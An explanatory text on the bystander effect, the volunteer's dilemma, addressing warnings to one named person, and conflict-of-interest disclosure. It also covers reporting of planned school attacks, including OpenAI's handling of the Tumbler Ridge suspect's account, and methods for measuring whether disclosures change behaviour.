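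The students could not see how the other listeners reacted, so they could not have been reassured by the others' calm. Some worried about making fools of themselves, but those who thought they were the only listener had to face the same experimenter. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore the most likely explanation for the difference between the groups. In one version, the other listener claimed to be a premedical student who sometimes worked in an emergency ward. All five students who heard this still reported the seizure, though five is too few to show that people never leave emergencies to an expert.

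Latané and Darley's other well-known experiment of 1968 let bystanders see one another. Students at Columbia University filled in a questionnaire while smoke came through a vent in the wall. Of the 24 who were alone, 18 reported it within six minutes. Of the ten who each sat with two of the researchers' accomplices, who ignored the smoke, only one reported it. When three real participants sat together, someone reported it in only three of the eight groups, even though smoke eventually filled the room, according to a textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico.

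People in groups took longer to notice the smoke, perhaps because looking around a room full of strangers seems rude. Those who did not report it had found harmless explanations, such as a leaking air conditioner, and none of them suggested a fire. They were also in the same room and could see that nobody had gone for help, so they had less reason to leave the job to someone else than people in the seizure experiment did. Pluralistic ignorance explains this result better, although some may have been too embarrassed to be the first to leave.

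In 1976, Latané and Darley tried to separate these influences by using cameras and screens to control whether a participant could see another bystander, be seen by them, both or neither. Knowing that someone else was present reduced helping. Seeing a bystander who did nothing reduced it further, and so did being watched. People helped least when all three influences were present, as they usually are in a meeting.

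### What happened to Kitty Genovese

Darley and Latané began their research after the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in March 1964. Two weeks after her death, The New York Times reported that 38 citizens had watched her killer attack her three times over more than half an hour, and that nobody called the police until she was dead. The newspaper's obituary of the killer, reprinted in The Bend Bulletin as *His killing of Genovese shocked the nation* (2016), calls this account erroneous and says it grossly exaggerated the number of witnesses, though some neighbours did ignore cries for help.

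Manning, Levine and Collins (2007), in *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, compared the story with the trial records. Five neighbours testified. Three of them had seen Genovese and her attacker together, but none reported seeing the stabbing. One saw the two standing close together, "not fighting or anything", and went back to bed. Another shouted and frightened the attacker away, after which Genovese got up and walked unsteadily round the corner. The attacker later found her in a stairwell at the back of the building, where the trial witnesses could not see them.

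A man who was 15 at the time later swore that his father had rung the police after the first attack. Sophie Farrar, another neighbour, reportedly rang them when she heard what had happened and then ran to Genovese's side. Some of these accounts date from decades later, so Manning and colleagues do not treat them as proof of how many people called. A former prosecutor believed more than 38 people might have heard the screams.

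The correction changes the explanation for the neighbours' inaction. Some did not notice or understand the attack, because the part they saw did not look like a murder, and those who saw Genovese walk away had some reason to think that the shout had worked. The correction does not undermine the experiments, which tested the effect of other bystanders directly. But the case does not show that 38 people each left a known murder to someone else, because few of them knew it was a murder.

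### Why a larger crowd can still be safer

A victim needs only one person to help, so a fall in each bystander's willingness does not necessarily leave the victim worse off. If each of *n* bystanders has a probability *P* of helping, and they decide independently, the probability that at least one helps is

1 − (1 − *P*)^*n*

In the seizure experiment, a lone bystander had an 85% chance of reporting before the voice stopped. Two bystanders with a 62% chance each would give the victim an 86% chance of help, and five with a 31% chance each would give him 84%. The extra people almost exactly made up for each person's lower chance of reporting, but help took longer to come. Darley and Latané estimated that by 45 seconds the victim had about a 50% chance of having received help from a lone bystander and no chance of having received it from a group of five.

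The formula fails when bystanders influence one another. When alone, 75% of people reported the smoke. If people in groups of three had acted independently, at least one would have reported it about 98% of the time. Only 38% of the groups did, so a group was less likely to report the smoke than one person alone.

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. The presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations on average. If half of people would help when alone, roughly 36% would help when others are present. At that rate, if bystanders act independently, a victim would have a 59% chance of help with two bystanders and a 90% chance with five, compared with 50% with one.

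The effect was weaker when the emergency seemed dangerous. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an earlier experiment by Peter Fischer and others in which participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of participants helped if they were alone and 6% if someone else was with them. When he was large and looked brutal, 44% helped if they were alone and 40% if someone else was with them. Fischer and colleagues suggest that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly. Other bystanders can also offer physical support to someone who wants to step in.

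Street fights are usually visible and dangerous. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues examined surveillance footage of 219 conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence, in *Would I be Helped?* At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them. Each additional bystander raised the odds that someone would intervene by about 10%, with a plausible range of 3% to 18%. At 10%, ten more bystanders would raise an 80% chance of help to about 91%.

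On average, about 16 bystanders were present and nearly four intervened. Most people at a typical incident did not help, but the victim usually got help from someone. The footage doesn't show whether the same people would have been more willing to help if they had been alone. Philpot and colleagues counted everyone except the two people in conflict as a bystander, so some bystanders may have been their friends. They also counted a calming gesture as an intervention even if it did not end the fight.

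People who receive a warning in a shared inbox can't see who else has read it, and the danger may be months away. Their situation is probably closer to that of the students at the intercom than to that of the crowd at a fight outside a bar.

### The volunteer's dilemma

People may leave a job to others even when they feel fully responsible for it, because someone else might do it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann called this the *volunteer's dilemma* in 1985. Suppose several neighbours will lose their heating unless one of them rings the gas company. Each would gain *b* = £100 from having the fault repaired, and making the call would take time worth *c* = £20.

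Let *q* be the probability that any one neighbour does nothing, and *N* the number of neighbours. A neighbour who rings gains *b* − *c* for certain. One who does nothing gains *b* unless all the others do nothing too, which happens with probability *q*^(*N*−1). If neighbours are to be equally willing to ring or not, the two choices must pay the same:

*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*^(*N*−1))

This gives *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*N*−1)). The probability that nobody rings is *q*^*N*, or

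(*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N*−1))

With these costs, *c*/*b* is 0.2. The formulas apply to two or more people, since a lone neighbour always gains by ringing.

| Neighbours | Chance that each one rings | Chance that nobody rings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

As the group grows, the chance that nobody rings approaches 20%. If the call were easier and took only £5 worth of time, the chance that none of ten neighbours rang would fall from 17% to about 4%. A sender who wants people to ring should therefore at least give them the number.

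The model assumes that each person knows about the problem, has as much to gain and lose as the others, cares only about their own gain, and decides at the same moment without talking to anyone, and that a single call is enough. Real neighbours can talk, or wait to see whether the heating comes back. Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith (2017) had people play the game in a laboratory. Each player volunteered less often in larger groups, as the model predicts, but contrary to the model, groups without any volunteer became rarer. The researchers attributed this to randomness in people's choices, which the model leaves out. The prediction about individuals therefore has better support than the prediction that large groups fail more often.

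The table also describes only one of the game's equilibria. If everyone expects Mrs Shah at number 4 to make the call, she is better off making it, since otherwise she loses her heating, and the others are better off leaving it to her. The same would be true of any other neighbour, and the model doesn't determine which one will call. The gas company can settle this by writing to Mrs Shah and telling the others it has done so. It only has to make it clear to her that nobody else will ring, without making her feel guilty or more public-spirited.

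### Knowing what the others know

Whether Mrs Shah rings about the fault may depend on what she thinks her neighbour Mr Reid knows. If only she has heard about it, she has to ring. If she discovers that he has heard too but believes he is the only one, she can expect him to ring and leave it to him. If she then learns that he has found out she knows, but thinks she believes she is the only one, she can expect him to leave it to her, so she should ring.

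Kyle Thomas, Julian De Freitas, Peter DeScioli and Steven Pinker (2016) tested whether people think this way. In three experiments, they put participants in groups of two or five, told them about a fictional person who needed help from at least one volunteer, and varied what each participant knew about what the others knew. Willingness to help rose and fell with each added layer of knowledge, much as it does for Mrs Shah. When everyone knew that everyone knew, participants in the larger groups were less willing to help, the usual bystander effect.

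The number of bystanders alone can't easily explain these results, because it stayed the same while the participants' knowledge changed. But the participants were deciding how to treat a fictional person and had plenty of time to work out who knew what. People who hear someone choking over an intercom have less chance to reason this way.

When a warning goes to a visible list of recipients, each of them learns that the others know, but not who will act. The same can happen when several schoolmates hear a threat and each expects another to tell a teacher. Hiding the list might make each recipient think they are the only one, but several may then act at once, and a recipient who discovers the trick has a reason to leave the next warning to others. Naming the person who will act, in front of everyone, avoids both problems. The others then know that they can leave the job to that person, and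 whom to remind.

### One recipient or several

In *Private E-mail Requests and the Diffusion of Responsibility* (2002), Greg Barron and Eldad Yechiam sent people at an Israeli university an e-mail asking whether it had a biology faculty. Some recipients saw only their own address at the top, while others saw it in a list of five. People who thought they were the only recipient were more likely to reply, and their answers were longer and more helpful.

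A sender who only wants somebody to reply may still do better with the longer list. Suppose that 60% of people answer an e-mail addressed to them alone. A message to five people is more likely to get at least one reply unless each person's response rate falls below about 17%. One reply is enough for a trivial question, but if a warning calls for a day's work, one of the five may answer "Thanks, this looks serious" and leave the work to the rest.

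The same thing seems to happen in hospitals, where much more is at stake. Hardeep Singh and colleagues (2009) examined 1,196 electronic alerts about abnormal scans at a clinic for American veterans. When an alert went to two clinicians instead of one, the odds that the patient would lack timely follow-up were about twice as high. The hospital did not choose at random which alerts went to two clinicians, and it may have sent alerts to two more often when it was unclear whose patient it was. Even so, a second recipient did not provide the protection one might expect.

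### How to address a warning

A tenant who finds that a fire door won't close would probably do better to follow these steps than to write to everyone at the housing association whose address she can find.

1. Find someone who can do what is needed or order it. In an organisation, this means someone with the *decision right*, the recognised authority to order a given act.
2. Address that person by name, state the act, and make it clear that you are asking only them. If others need to know, tell them who has the job.
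3. Ask for a reply that states what the person will do and when.
4. Set a deadline for the reply that leaves time for someone else to act.
5. Say whom you will contact next if there is no answer, and contact them as soon as the deadline passes.

Her message might read:

> Ms Okafor, the third-floor fire door at Elm House won't close, so smoke could spread into the stairwell. Please send a joiner today. I'm asking only you. Could you tell me by noon when the joiner will arrive? If I haven't heard from you by then, I'll ring Mr Hale, the duty manager.

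If a joiner needs three hours to reach the building and repair the door, somebody has to order the work by three for it to be finished by six. The noon deadline leaves her three hours to find someone else.

Addressing one person is the method with the best evidence. In a 1975 study on a New York beach, Thomas Moriarty had an accomplice leave a radio on a blanket for a second accomplice to steal. Only 20% of people tried to stop the thief when the first accomplice had not asked them to watch the radio, compared with about 95% when the accomplice had. These people had also agreed to watch it, so the result combines the effect of choosing one person with that of getting a promise. Patrick Markey (2000) studied requests for help in 400 online chat groups. Help took longer to arrive when more people were present, but asking someone by name almost eliminated the delay.

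An acknowledgement helps only if it commits the person to something. In the hospital study, clinicians acknowledged an alert simply by opening it. Follow-up was late for 7.3% of acknowledged alerts and 9.7% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. There is better evidence for having emergency teams repeat orders back. In video recordings of 89 children's trauma cases, Osama El-Shafy and colleagues (2018) found that teams completed repeated orders at about 3.6 times the rate of orders that nobody repeated. Staff may have been more likely to repeat orders that were easy to carry out, so repeating them may not explain the whole difference. The finding still supports asking Ms Okafor when the joiner will arrive instead of requesting a read receipt.

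The evidence on deadlines is mixed. Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir (1992) offered students $5 to complete and return a questionnaire. It was returned by 60% of those given five days, 42% of those given three weeks and 25% of those given no deadline. But when Stephen Knowles and colleagues (2022) invited people to complete an online survey in return for a donation to charity, the response rate was highest with no deadline and lowest with a deadline of a month. They suggested that people take a distant deadline as permission to put the task off, and may then forget it. A sender should therefore set a short deadline, and should not add a distant one just to have a date.

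Naming the next person has the least direct evidence, and the argument for it is mostly arithmetic. If each person has a 60% chance of acting when asked alone, asking a second person after the first has failed to respond raises the overall chance to 84%, and asking a third raises it to 94%. These figures assume that the failures are unrelated, which would be wrong if all three people were at the same conference. The tenant should also wait until noon before asking Mr Hale to act. If she asks both people at nine, each may leave the other to deal with the door, as the clinicians who shared an alert may have done.

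Some emergencies don't allow time to ask people in turn. Someone who finds a fire should warn everyone in the building at once, because they all need to get out. But only one person needs to ring the fire brigade, so whoever raises the alarm can point to a colleague and say, "Daniel, ring 999 now and tell me when they're on their way." If Daniel doesn't start dialling, they can ask the person next to him.

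## When the disclosure is a confession

The tenant who reported the fire door had no reason to mislead Ms Okafor. A confession is harder to respond to because the speaker is also the source of the danger, as when a financial adviser admits to a client that she earns commission on a fund she recommends, or a teenager tells a friend he plans to bring a gun to school.

The admission can also change how the adviser and client treat each other. The client may decide that anyone who volunteers such an awkward fact must be honest. The adviser may feel that any loss is now the client's responsibility, since he knew about the commission. And the client may find it harder to turn her down once they both know what his refusal would cost her.

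### The jar of coins

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore argued in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that disclosing a conflict of interest can leave the recipient worse off. Their best-known evidence is an experiment with jars of coins, which Cain describes in full in a dissertation of the same title.

The 147 participants, all students at Carnegie Mellon University, were either estimators or advisers. Estimators guessed the value of the coins in six jars and earned up to $5 for a guess close to the true value. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Advisers could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Each adviser wrote down a suggested value, which the experimenter passed to an estimator, and nobody knew who had advised whom.

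One group of advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. The other two groups had a conflict of interest: they earned more the further the estimator's guess was above the true value, up to $5.50. In one of these groups, the estimator saw a note in large bold type under the suggestion explaining how the adviser was paid. In the other, the estimator learned nothing about the adviser's pay. The jars held $18.16 on average.

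| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers suggested about $3 more than they privately thought a jar was worth when their conflict was undisclosed, and about $7 more when it was disclosed. Estimators partly allowed for this. The average gap between the adviser's suggestion and the estimator's guess grew from $5.17 to $7.64 with disclosure, though an increase of that size could have been chance. The extra correction of about $2.50 was smaller than the extra exaggeration of about $4.

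After disclosure, individual guesses were further off, even though the average guess was almost exactly right. Most students undervalued the jars, so inflated advice pushed the average towards the truth. Estimators were paid for their individual guesses and earned less after disclosure, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

A second experiment avoided this problem by using the sale prices of local houses, which people could estimate more accurately. Each estimator kept the same adviser for four houses, and the advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for an average of about $190,000. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,000 without disclosure and $255,000 with it, and the estimators' guesses averaged $221,000 and $230,000 respectively. Estimators clearly discounted the advice more after a disclosure, which made them more accurate than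 if they hadn't. But with disclosure they still earned only 87 cents a house, compared with $1.37 without it, because the advice had got worse by more than they allowed for.

Cain offers two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. They may have expected estimators to discount the advice and raised it to compensate. Or they may have felt less guilty about misleading someone who knew about the conflict, which psychologists call *moral licensing*. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms in later experiments. However, *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* found no sign of moral licensing. Advisers in that study did not think deception more acceptable after a disclosure, and they gave deceptive advice as often with disclosure as without it.

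The estimators' difficulty is easier to explain, because a disclosure shows which way the advice is biased but not by how much, and people find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. Cain and Don Moore asked 112 students to estimate figures such as the population of the United States, after showing them a suggested answer 50% too high or too low. Some students also read that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up, or down. These warnings made no significant difference, and the students' answers still followed the suggestions. A client could avoid this by writing down what he would pay or invest before hearing the adviser's figure.

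A confession can even increase trust. Taha and Petrocelli (2015), in *Disclosures About Disclosures*, suggest that people may take disclosure as a sign that the adviser is trustworthy. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that readers who saw a blogger's disclosure thought the blogger more expert and were more persuaded, but less so when they stopped to think about it. In several of the experiments below, however, disclosure lowered trust.

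### Why it becomes harder to refuse

People may follow advice they distrust because refusing it would be awkward. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain tested this in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013). They recruited members of the public in Pittsburgh to a research truck and paired strangers as advisers and choosers. The chooser picked between two die-roll lotteries with small prizes such as gift cards and chocolate bars. One lottery was plainly better, and 98% of people in a pilot test preferred it. In the conflicted pairs, the adviser won a prize only if the chooser took the worse lottery.

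Some of these advisers had to write on the advice form that they would get a die-roll if the chooser took the worse lottery and nothing otherwise. The chooser then decided while the adviser watched. With the disclosure, 76% of choosers took the worse lottery, compared with 42% without it. Choosers whose advisers had recommended the worse lottery trusted the advice less after a disclosure and were less pleased with their choice, but they also felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about saying no.

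The difference was even larger in a repeat with better prizes, including a $50 voucher (30% without disclosure and 75% with it). Sah and colleagues compare the situation to meeting a beggar. People may give when asked directly, even though they would have crossed the road to avoid being asked. Similarly, a disclosure such as "I earn a commission if you buy this" can sound like a request to buy.

They then tried several ways of reducing the pressure. The table shows the share of choosers who took the worse lottery after a disclosure.

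| Change | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| A third party disclosed the conflict instead of the adviser | 75% | 53% |
| A third party disclosed it, and the chooser knew that the adviser was unaware of this | 77% | 43% |
| The chooser could reconsider after the adviser had left | 71% | 41% |
| The chooser decided only after the adviser had left | 71% | 42% |

All four changes helped, but the disclosure still did not protect choosers. When choosers decided in private and the adviser had disclosed nothing, only 12% took the worse lottery. Some of the pressure apparently remained after the adviser had gone.

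The design also gave disclosure little chance to help, because choosers in these experiments could read both lists of prizes and hardly needed a warning about the adviser. In a final experiment, only the adviser knew what one of the prizes was, just as real advisers often know more than their clients. Disclosure still raised the share of choosers taking the worse lottery, from 55% to 82%. But giving up a gift card to do a stranger a favour is a small sacrifice, and people might be less obliging when their pensions are at stake.

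A refusal can also look like an accusation. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2018), in *Insinuation Anxiety*, found that people worried that rejecting advice after a disclosure would signal distrust. Suppose a surgeon tells her patient that she is paid for each patient who joins a drug trial. If he declines to join, she may think he suspects her of recruiting him for the money. Had she not told him about the payment, he could have refused without seeming to question her motives.

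The experiments suggest that the hospital should send the information about the fee separately, before the appointment, and let patients give their answer later to someone else. If the hospital doesn't do this, a patient can say, "I never decide on the day. I'll ring the clinic on Thursday."

### When disclosing a conflict helps

The advisers in these experiments could not get rid of their conflicts, but a real doctor can refuse a drug company's gifts. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) tested whether having to disclose a conflict would make people avoid it. Advisers saw a grid of 900 dots and knew how many were filled in. Advisees saw only nine of the dots, read the advice, and estimated the total number filled in.

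When advisers had no choice about the conflict, disclosure again did harm, raising their advice from an average of 29 dots too high to 92. Sah and Loewenstein then let 101 new advisers choose between being paid for an accurate estimate and being paid more for one that was at least 100 dots too high. Of those who did not have to disclose their choice, 63% accepted the conflict, compared with 33% of those who had to. With disclosure, the share of advisees whose estimates were within ten dots of the right answer rose from 14% to 35%.

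Advisers who refused the conflict earned less on average ($1.79, against $3.33), and 74% of them gave an ethical reason for refusing. In a third experiment, with university alumni, 39% accepted the conflict when nobody would learn of it, 16% when they had to disclose it, and 23% when disclosure was optional but advisees would be told if the adviser had declined to disclose. Disclosure rules are therefore more likely to work on conflicts that advisers can refuse, such as gifts, speaking fees and outside shareholdings, than on a salary that consists of commission.

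Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that experiments in which disclosure protects recipients often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Most doctors with a conflict believe their own advice, so a patient who looks for signs of dishonesty will find none. This objection is weaker against Sah and Loewenstein's result, because the benefit there came mainly from advisers choosing to avoid the conflict of interest and did not depend on advisees detecting bias.

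Evidence from real clinics is less alarming than the laboratory results. *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial with 1,903 patients of an American hospital whose doctors had each earned more than $20,000 from industry in the previous year. Patients who received a written disclosure before their appointment knew more about the doctors' conflicts than the other patients did, but the disclosure did not measurably change their trust or whether they attended. The trial therefore found neither harm on these measures nor any sign that patients used the information. It did not test whether doctors gave different advice.

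Laws that require companies or doctors to publish payments have had mixed effects. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) cites research finding that a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, both branded and generic. Whether this was good for patients depends on how many needed the drugs. After a 2012 federal law, average payments to prescribers barely changed, but companies paid more to fewer doctors. In states that required public disclosure, payments fell for doctors who accepted less than $100 and rose for those who accepted more. Publicity may deter people with small conflicts of interest but not those with the largest. Sah (2023) therefore argues in *The paradox of disclosure* for policies that resolve conflicts instead of merely revealing them.

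### Admitting only part of it

A disclosure can be true and still leave out most of the fault. An employee who has taken £5,000 from the till may admit to taking £500, which could persuade the manager to stop looking.

Eyal Peer, Alessandro Acquisti and Shaul Shalvi studied such partial confessions in a 2014 paper. They paid people for correctly predicting coin tosses but let them report their own scores, so anyone could cheat. Participants could then admit to overstating their scores. The researchers could not check individual predictions, but luck rarely produces a perfect score. Partial confessions were common, especially among people who had cheated as much as they could. A partial confession was more believable than no confession, as these people had expected.

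People who confessed partially were wrong about how it would make them feel. They felt worse than those who confessed fully or not at all, both in the experiments and in their accounts of confessions from their own lives. Participants chose how much to admit, so people who already felt bad may have been more inclined to confess to something. The sums were also tiny, and someone who could lose a job or go to prison has a much stronger reason to hold back.

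The manager should treat the £500 as a minimum until the till records support it as the total. He could ask, "What else will I find when I check the rest of the year?" and then check the records regardless of the answer. Punishing a full confession as severely as a concealed theft would give the next employee little reason to tell him everything.

### Telling someone about a planned attack

People who intend to harm others sometimes tell someone first. In 2002, the US Secret Service and Department of Education published a study of 37 attacks at American schools between 1974 and 2000. In 30 of them (81%), at least one other person knew that the attacker was thinking about or planning an attack, and in 22 (59%) more than one person did. In 28 of the 30 cases, someone who knew was a friend, schoolmate or sibling, while adults seldom knew. Some people knew exactly what the attacker planned, and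 others knew only that something bad was going to happen.

The study covered only attacks that took place. It left out students who made similar remarks and did nothing, so these figures do not show how likely a student who talks about an attack is to carry it out. It also left out plots that somebody stopped, so it exaggerates how often telling fails or never happens. In 2021, the Secret Service published a study of 67 school plots that never became attacks. Many came to light because the plotter had talked about the plan and another student reported it.

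William Pollack, William Modzeleski and Georgeann Rooney studied why some students report a planned school attack and others do not. For a 2008 report by the same two agencies, they interviewed 15 people who had known about such a plan, some of whom had come forward. Several of those who kept quiet had not believed the attacker would do it. Others thought he might, but believed they had more time than they did. Students were more willing to speak up if they had a good relationship with a member of staff, and less willing if they expected teachers to interrogate or punish them. Parents also influenced the decision, in both directions.

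Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common each reason is, and people may remember their motives in a way that makes them feel less guilty. But the reasons call for different remedies. A student who thinks her friend is joking needs to know that she can report the remark without first deciding whether he meant it, which is an adult's job. A better hotline would not solve her problem. A student who fears interrogation needs a staff member he trusts and a clear account of what will happen after he reports. Neither should assume that someone else will report the threat, because other witnesses may be assuming the same thing, an effect known as diffusion of responsibility.

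A student reported for a remark may face suspension or a police visit over a bad joke. A school can reduce this harm by starting with a conversation and checking whether the student has access to weapons. This also makes it easier for friends to report a remark, since they are less likely to feel that they are ruining someone's life.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

Companies that run chatbots now receive such disclosures too. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then died by suicide. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, later confirmed that it had identified the suspect's account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities". According to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*, the company considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, decided that the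 case did not meet its threshold of an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and banned the account. OpenAI said it had found no credible or imminent planning.

Other details come from anonymous sources who spoke to The Wall Street Journal. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* repeats the newspaper's report that the user had described scenarios involving gun violence, that an automated system flagged them, and that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. The RCMP confirmed that OpenAI contacted it after the shootings. Public information doesn't make clear whether the user ever stated an intention to attack anyone, so the chats may not have been a confession in the full sense.

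OpenAI later told the Canadian government that it had made its criteria more flexible, because a user may not mention the target, means and timing of planned violence. It said it would refer the same account to the police under the new rules, and that the user had opened a second account after the ban. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that lawsuits allege the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this. British Columbia has also sued, alleging that OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it promised (Tech Times, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026).

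A lower threshold would also have sent police the names of users who had written similar things and never attacked anyone, so whether the June 2025 decision was wrong depends partly on how many of those users there were. OpenAI cited privacy and the distress caused by needless police involvement as reasons for a high threshold, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago*.

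The imminence requirement is the weaker part of the original rule. It makes sense for police deciding whether to send officers to a house tonight, but a company that sees only a user's chats can rarely tell when an attack might happen. Some of the students Pollack and his colleagues interviewed misjudged the timing even though they knew the attacker. In this case, the attack came about eight months after the ban.

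The police had visited the suspect's home several times over mental health concerns and had once temporarily removed firearms, but they did not have the chats. OpenAI, which did, may have known nothing about the visits. It could have set a lower threshold for asking the police to check their records than for requesting an emergency response. Someone could then have seen both sets of facts, but OpenAI would also have reported more harmless users to the police.

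## Measuring whether a disclosure changed behaviour

If OpenAI reports more users to the police, or a council rewrites its flood warning, people will want to know whether the change helped. Counting how many people received or remember a message is easy, but it may not show much about what they did.

### Five outcomes

Suppose a council writes to households without a smoke alarm, warning them about fires and asking them to fit an alarm this month. A researcher could look for the letter's effect on five outcomes, in the order they should occur.

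| Outcome | What to check | How the answer can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Do residents remember what the letter asked? | People can remember a letter they ignored |
| Belief | Do they think a fire could kill them at home? | They may give the answer they think the council wants |
| Intention | Do they plan to fit an alarm this month? | Many who plan to will not |
| Act | Is there a working alarm on the ceiling? | Some will claim to have one, so somebody has to look |
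| Result in the world | Do fewer people die or suffer injuries in fires? | Serious fires are so rare that chance can hide or imitate an effect |

A survey might find that 70% of households remember the letter, 60% believe it and 40% intend to fit an alarm. If 12% then fit one, and 10% would have done so anyway, the letter has changed what 2% of households did. A council that relied on the survey would greatly overestimate the letter's effect. Deaths still might not fall, because the households that respond may already be careful, or may let the batteries run down.

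Something similar seems to have happened in England, where restaurants, cafés and takeaways with at least 250 employees have had to display calories since April 2022. *Evaluating the association between the introduction of mandatory calorie labelling and energy* surveyed 6,578 customers at 330 outlets before and after the law took effect. The odds that a customer noticed the labels more than doubled, as did the odds that they used them. Customers still underestimated the calories in their meals, but by about 61 calories less than before. They did not buy or eat significantly fewer calories.

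### Three designs and their errors

In a randomised trial, the council would draw lots to decide which households got the letter, so the two groups should otherwise differ only by chance. The trial can still mislead if recipients tell their neighbours about the letter, or if more people drop out of one group than the other. If the comparison households receive the usual fire-safety leaflet, the trial measures only what the letter adds to it. A trial that ends after a month can't show whether anyone replaces the batteries.

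A council that wants every household to get the letter eventually could stagger the letters, writing to one district each month and comparing it with districts still waiting. This accounts for anything that affects all the districts at once, such as a television programme about fires. The comparison is misleading if the council starts with districts where behaviour was about to change anyway, and it works badly if nearly every district gets the letter within a few weeks, because few are left to compare.

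The cheapest design is a before-and-after comparison, but a council using it may credit its warning letter with changes that had other causes. This risk is greater because authorities often issue warnings after something has gone wrong. If a town that averages three fire deaths a year has just had six, deaths will probably fall next year even if the council sends no letter.

A comparison town helps if the two towns would otherwise have changed in the same way. *Assessing the impact of a mandatory calorie labelling policy* reports that the share of people in England who noticed nutrition information when eating out rose from 16.0% in 2020 to 25.8% in 2022. That rise was only 4.8 percentage points greater than in places without a mandatory labelling law, and some of it came in 2021, before the English law took effect.

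### How many people a study needs

The letter in the example raised the share of households fitting an alarm from 10% to 12%. If each letter cost £1, the council would pay £50 for each extra alarm, which could well be worthwhile. A study should therefore be large enough to detect a rise of this size.

Researchers usually aim for 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. They also usually accept a 5% chance of declaring an effect when there is none. The number of households needed in each group is then roughly

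*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise from 10% to 12%, this gives

7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.1056) / 0.0004 ≈ 3,800

The council needs about 3,800 households in each group, or 7,600 in all. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so detecting a rise to only 11% would take nearly four times as many.

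With 200 households in each group, the study would detect the two-point rise only about one time in ten. Even if exactly 10% of each group fitted an alarm, the data would be consistent with anything from a six-point fall to a six-point rise. Someone reading that a study found "no effect" should check whether this range, called the *confidence interval*, includes an effect large enough to matter.

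*Behavioral and psychological impact of genome sequencing* describes a pilot trial with about 100 patients in each group. Six months after getting their results, 48% of the patients whose genomes had been sequenced reported changing at least one health behaviour, compared with 36% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but the data are consistent with sequencing having any effect from a very small decrease to an increase of about 25 percentage points. A trial would need about 260 patients in each group to have 80% power to detect a 12-point difference.

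### Genetic risk results

Combining small trials can give a clearer answer than any of them alone. In *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour*, Hollands, French and colleagues (2016) reviewed 18 trials in which some adults received DNA-based estimates of their risk of a disease that people could make less likely by changing their behaviour, such as lung cancer or type 2 diabetes. Some researchers had expected such personal information to be unusually motivating, while others had feared it would make people fatalistic.

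The review found no significant effect on smoking (six trials, 2,663 people), diet (seven trials, 1,784 people) or physical activity (six trials, 1,704 people). It also found no effect on motivation to change and no increase in depression or anxiety. The intention–behaviour gap therefore does not seem to explain why these disclosures failed, since they had not made people more motivated.

The physical activity result is fairly precise and rules out an average benefit of more than about 0.08 standard deviations. The smoking result is much less precise. If 15% of smokers would have quit without a DNA result, the data are consistent with anything from 10% to 19% quitting with one. Five of the six smoking trials relied on smokers' own reports, and Hollands and colleagues considered most of the evidence low quality. Some trials also gave the comparison group substantial help. In one trial at a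 British stop-smoking clinic, both groups received a leaflet and a 20-minute session on quitting, so the trial tested only what the DNA result added.

Later reviews broadly agree. *Genetic Pathways Underlying Individual Differences in Regular Physical Activity* concludes that genetic feedback generally does not change risky behaviour, although people told they have a high risk of melanoma may protect themselves more from the sun. It also cites a newer study that measured physical activity with accelerometers rather than self-reports and found no change. *Advancing the communication of genetic risk for cardiometabolic diseases* (Law, Sultan and colleagues, 2023) describes the findings of earlier reviews on diabetes, heart disease and obesity as mixed.

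### Calorie labels

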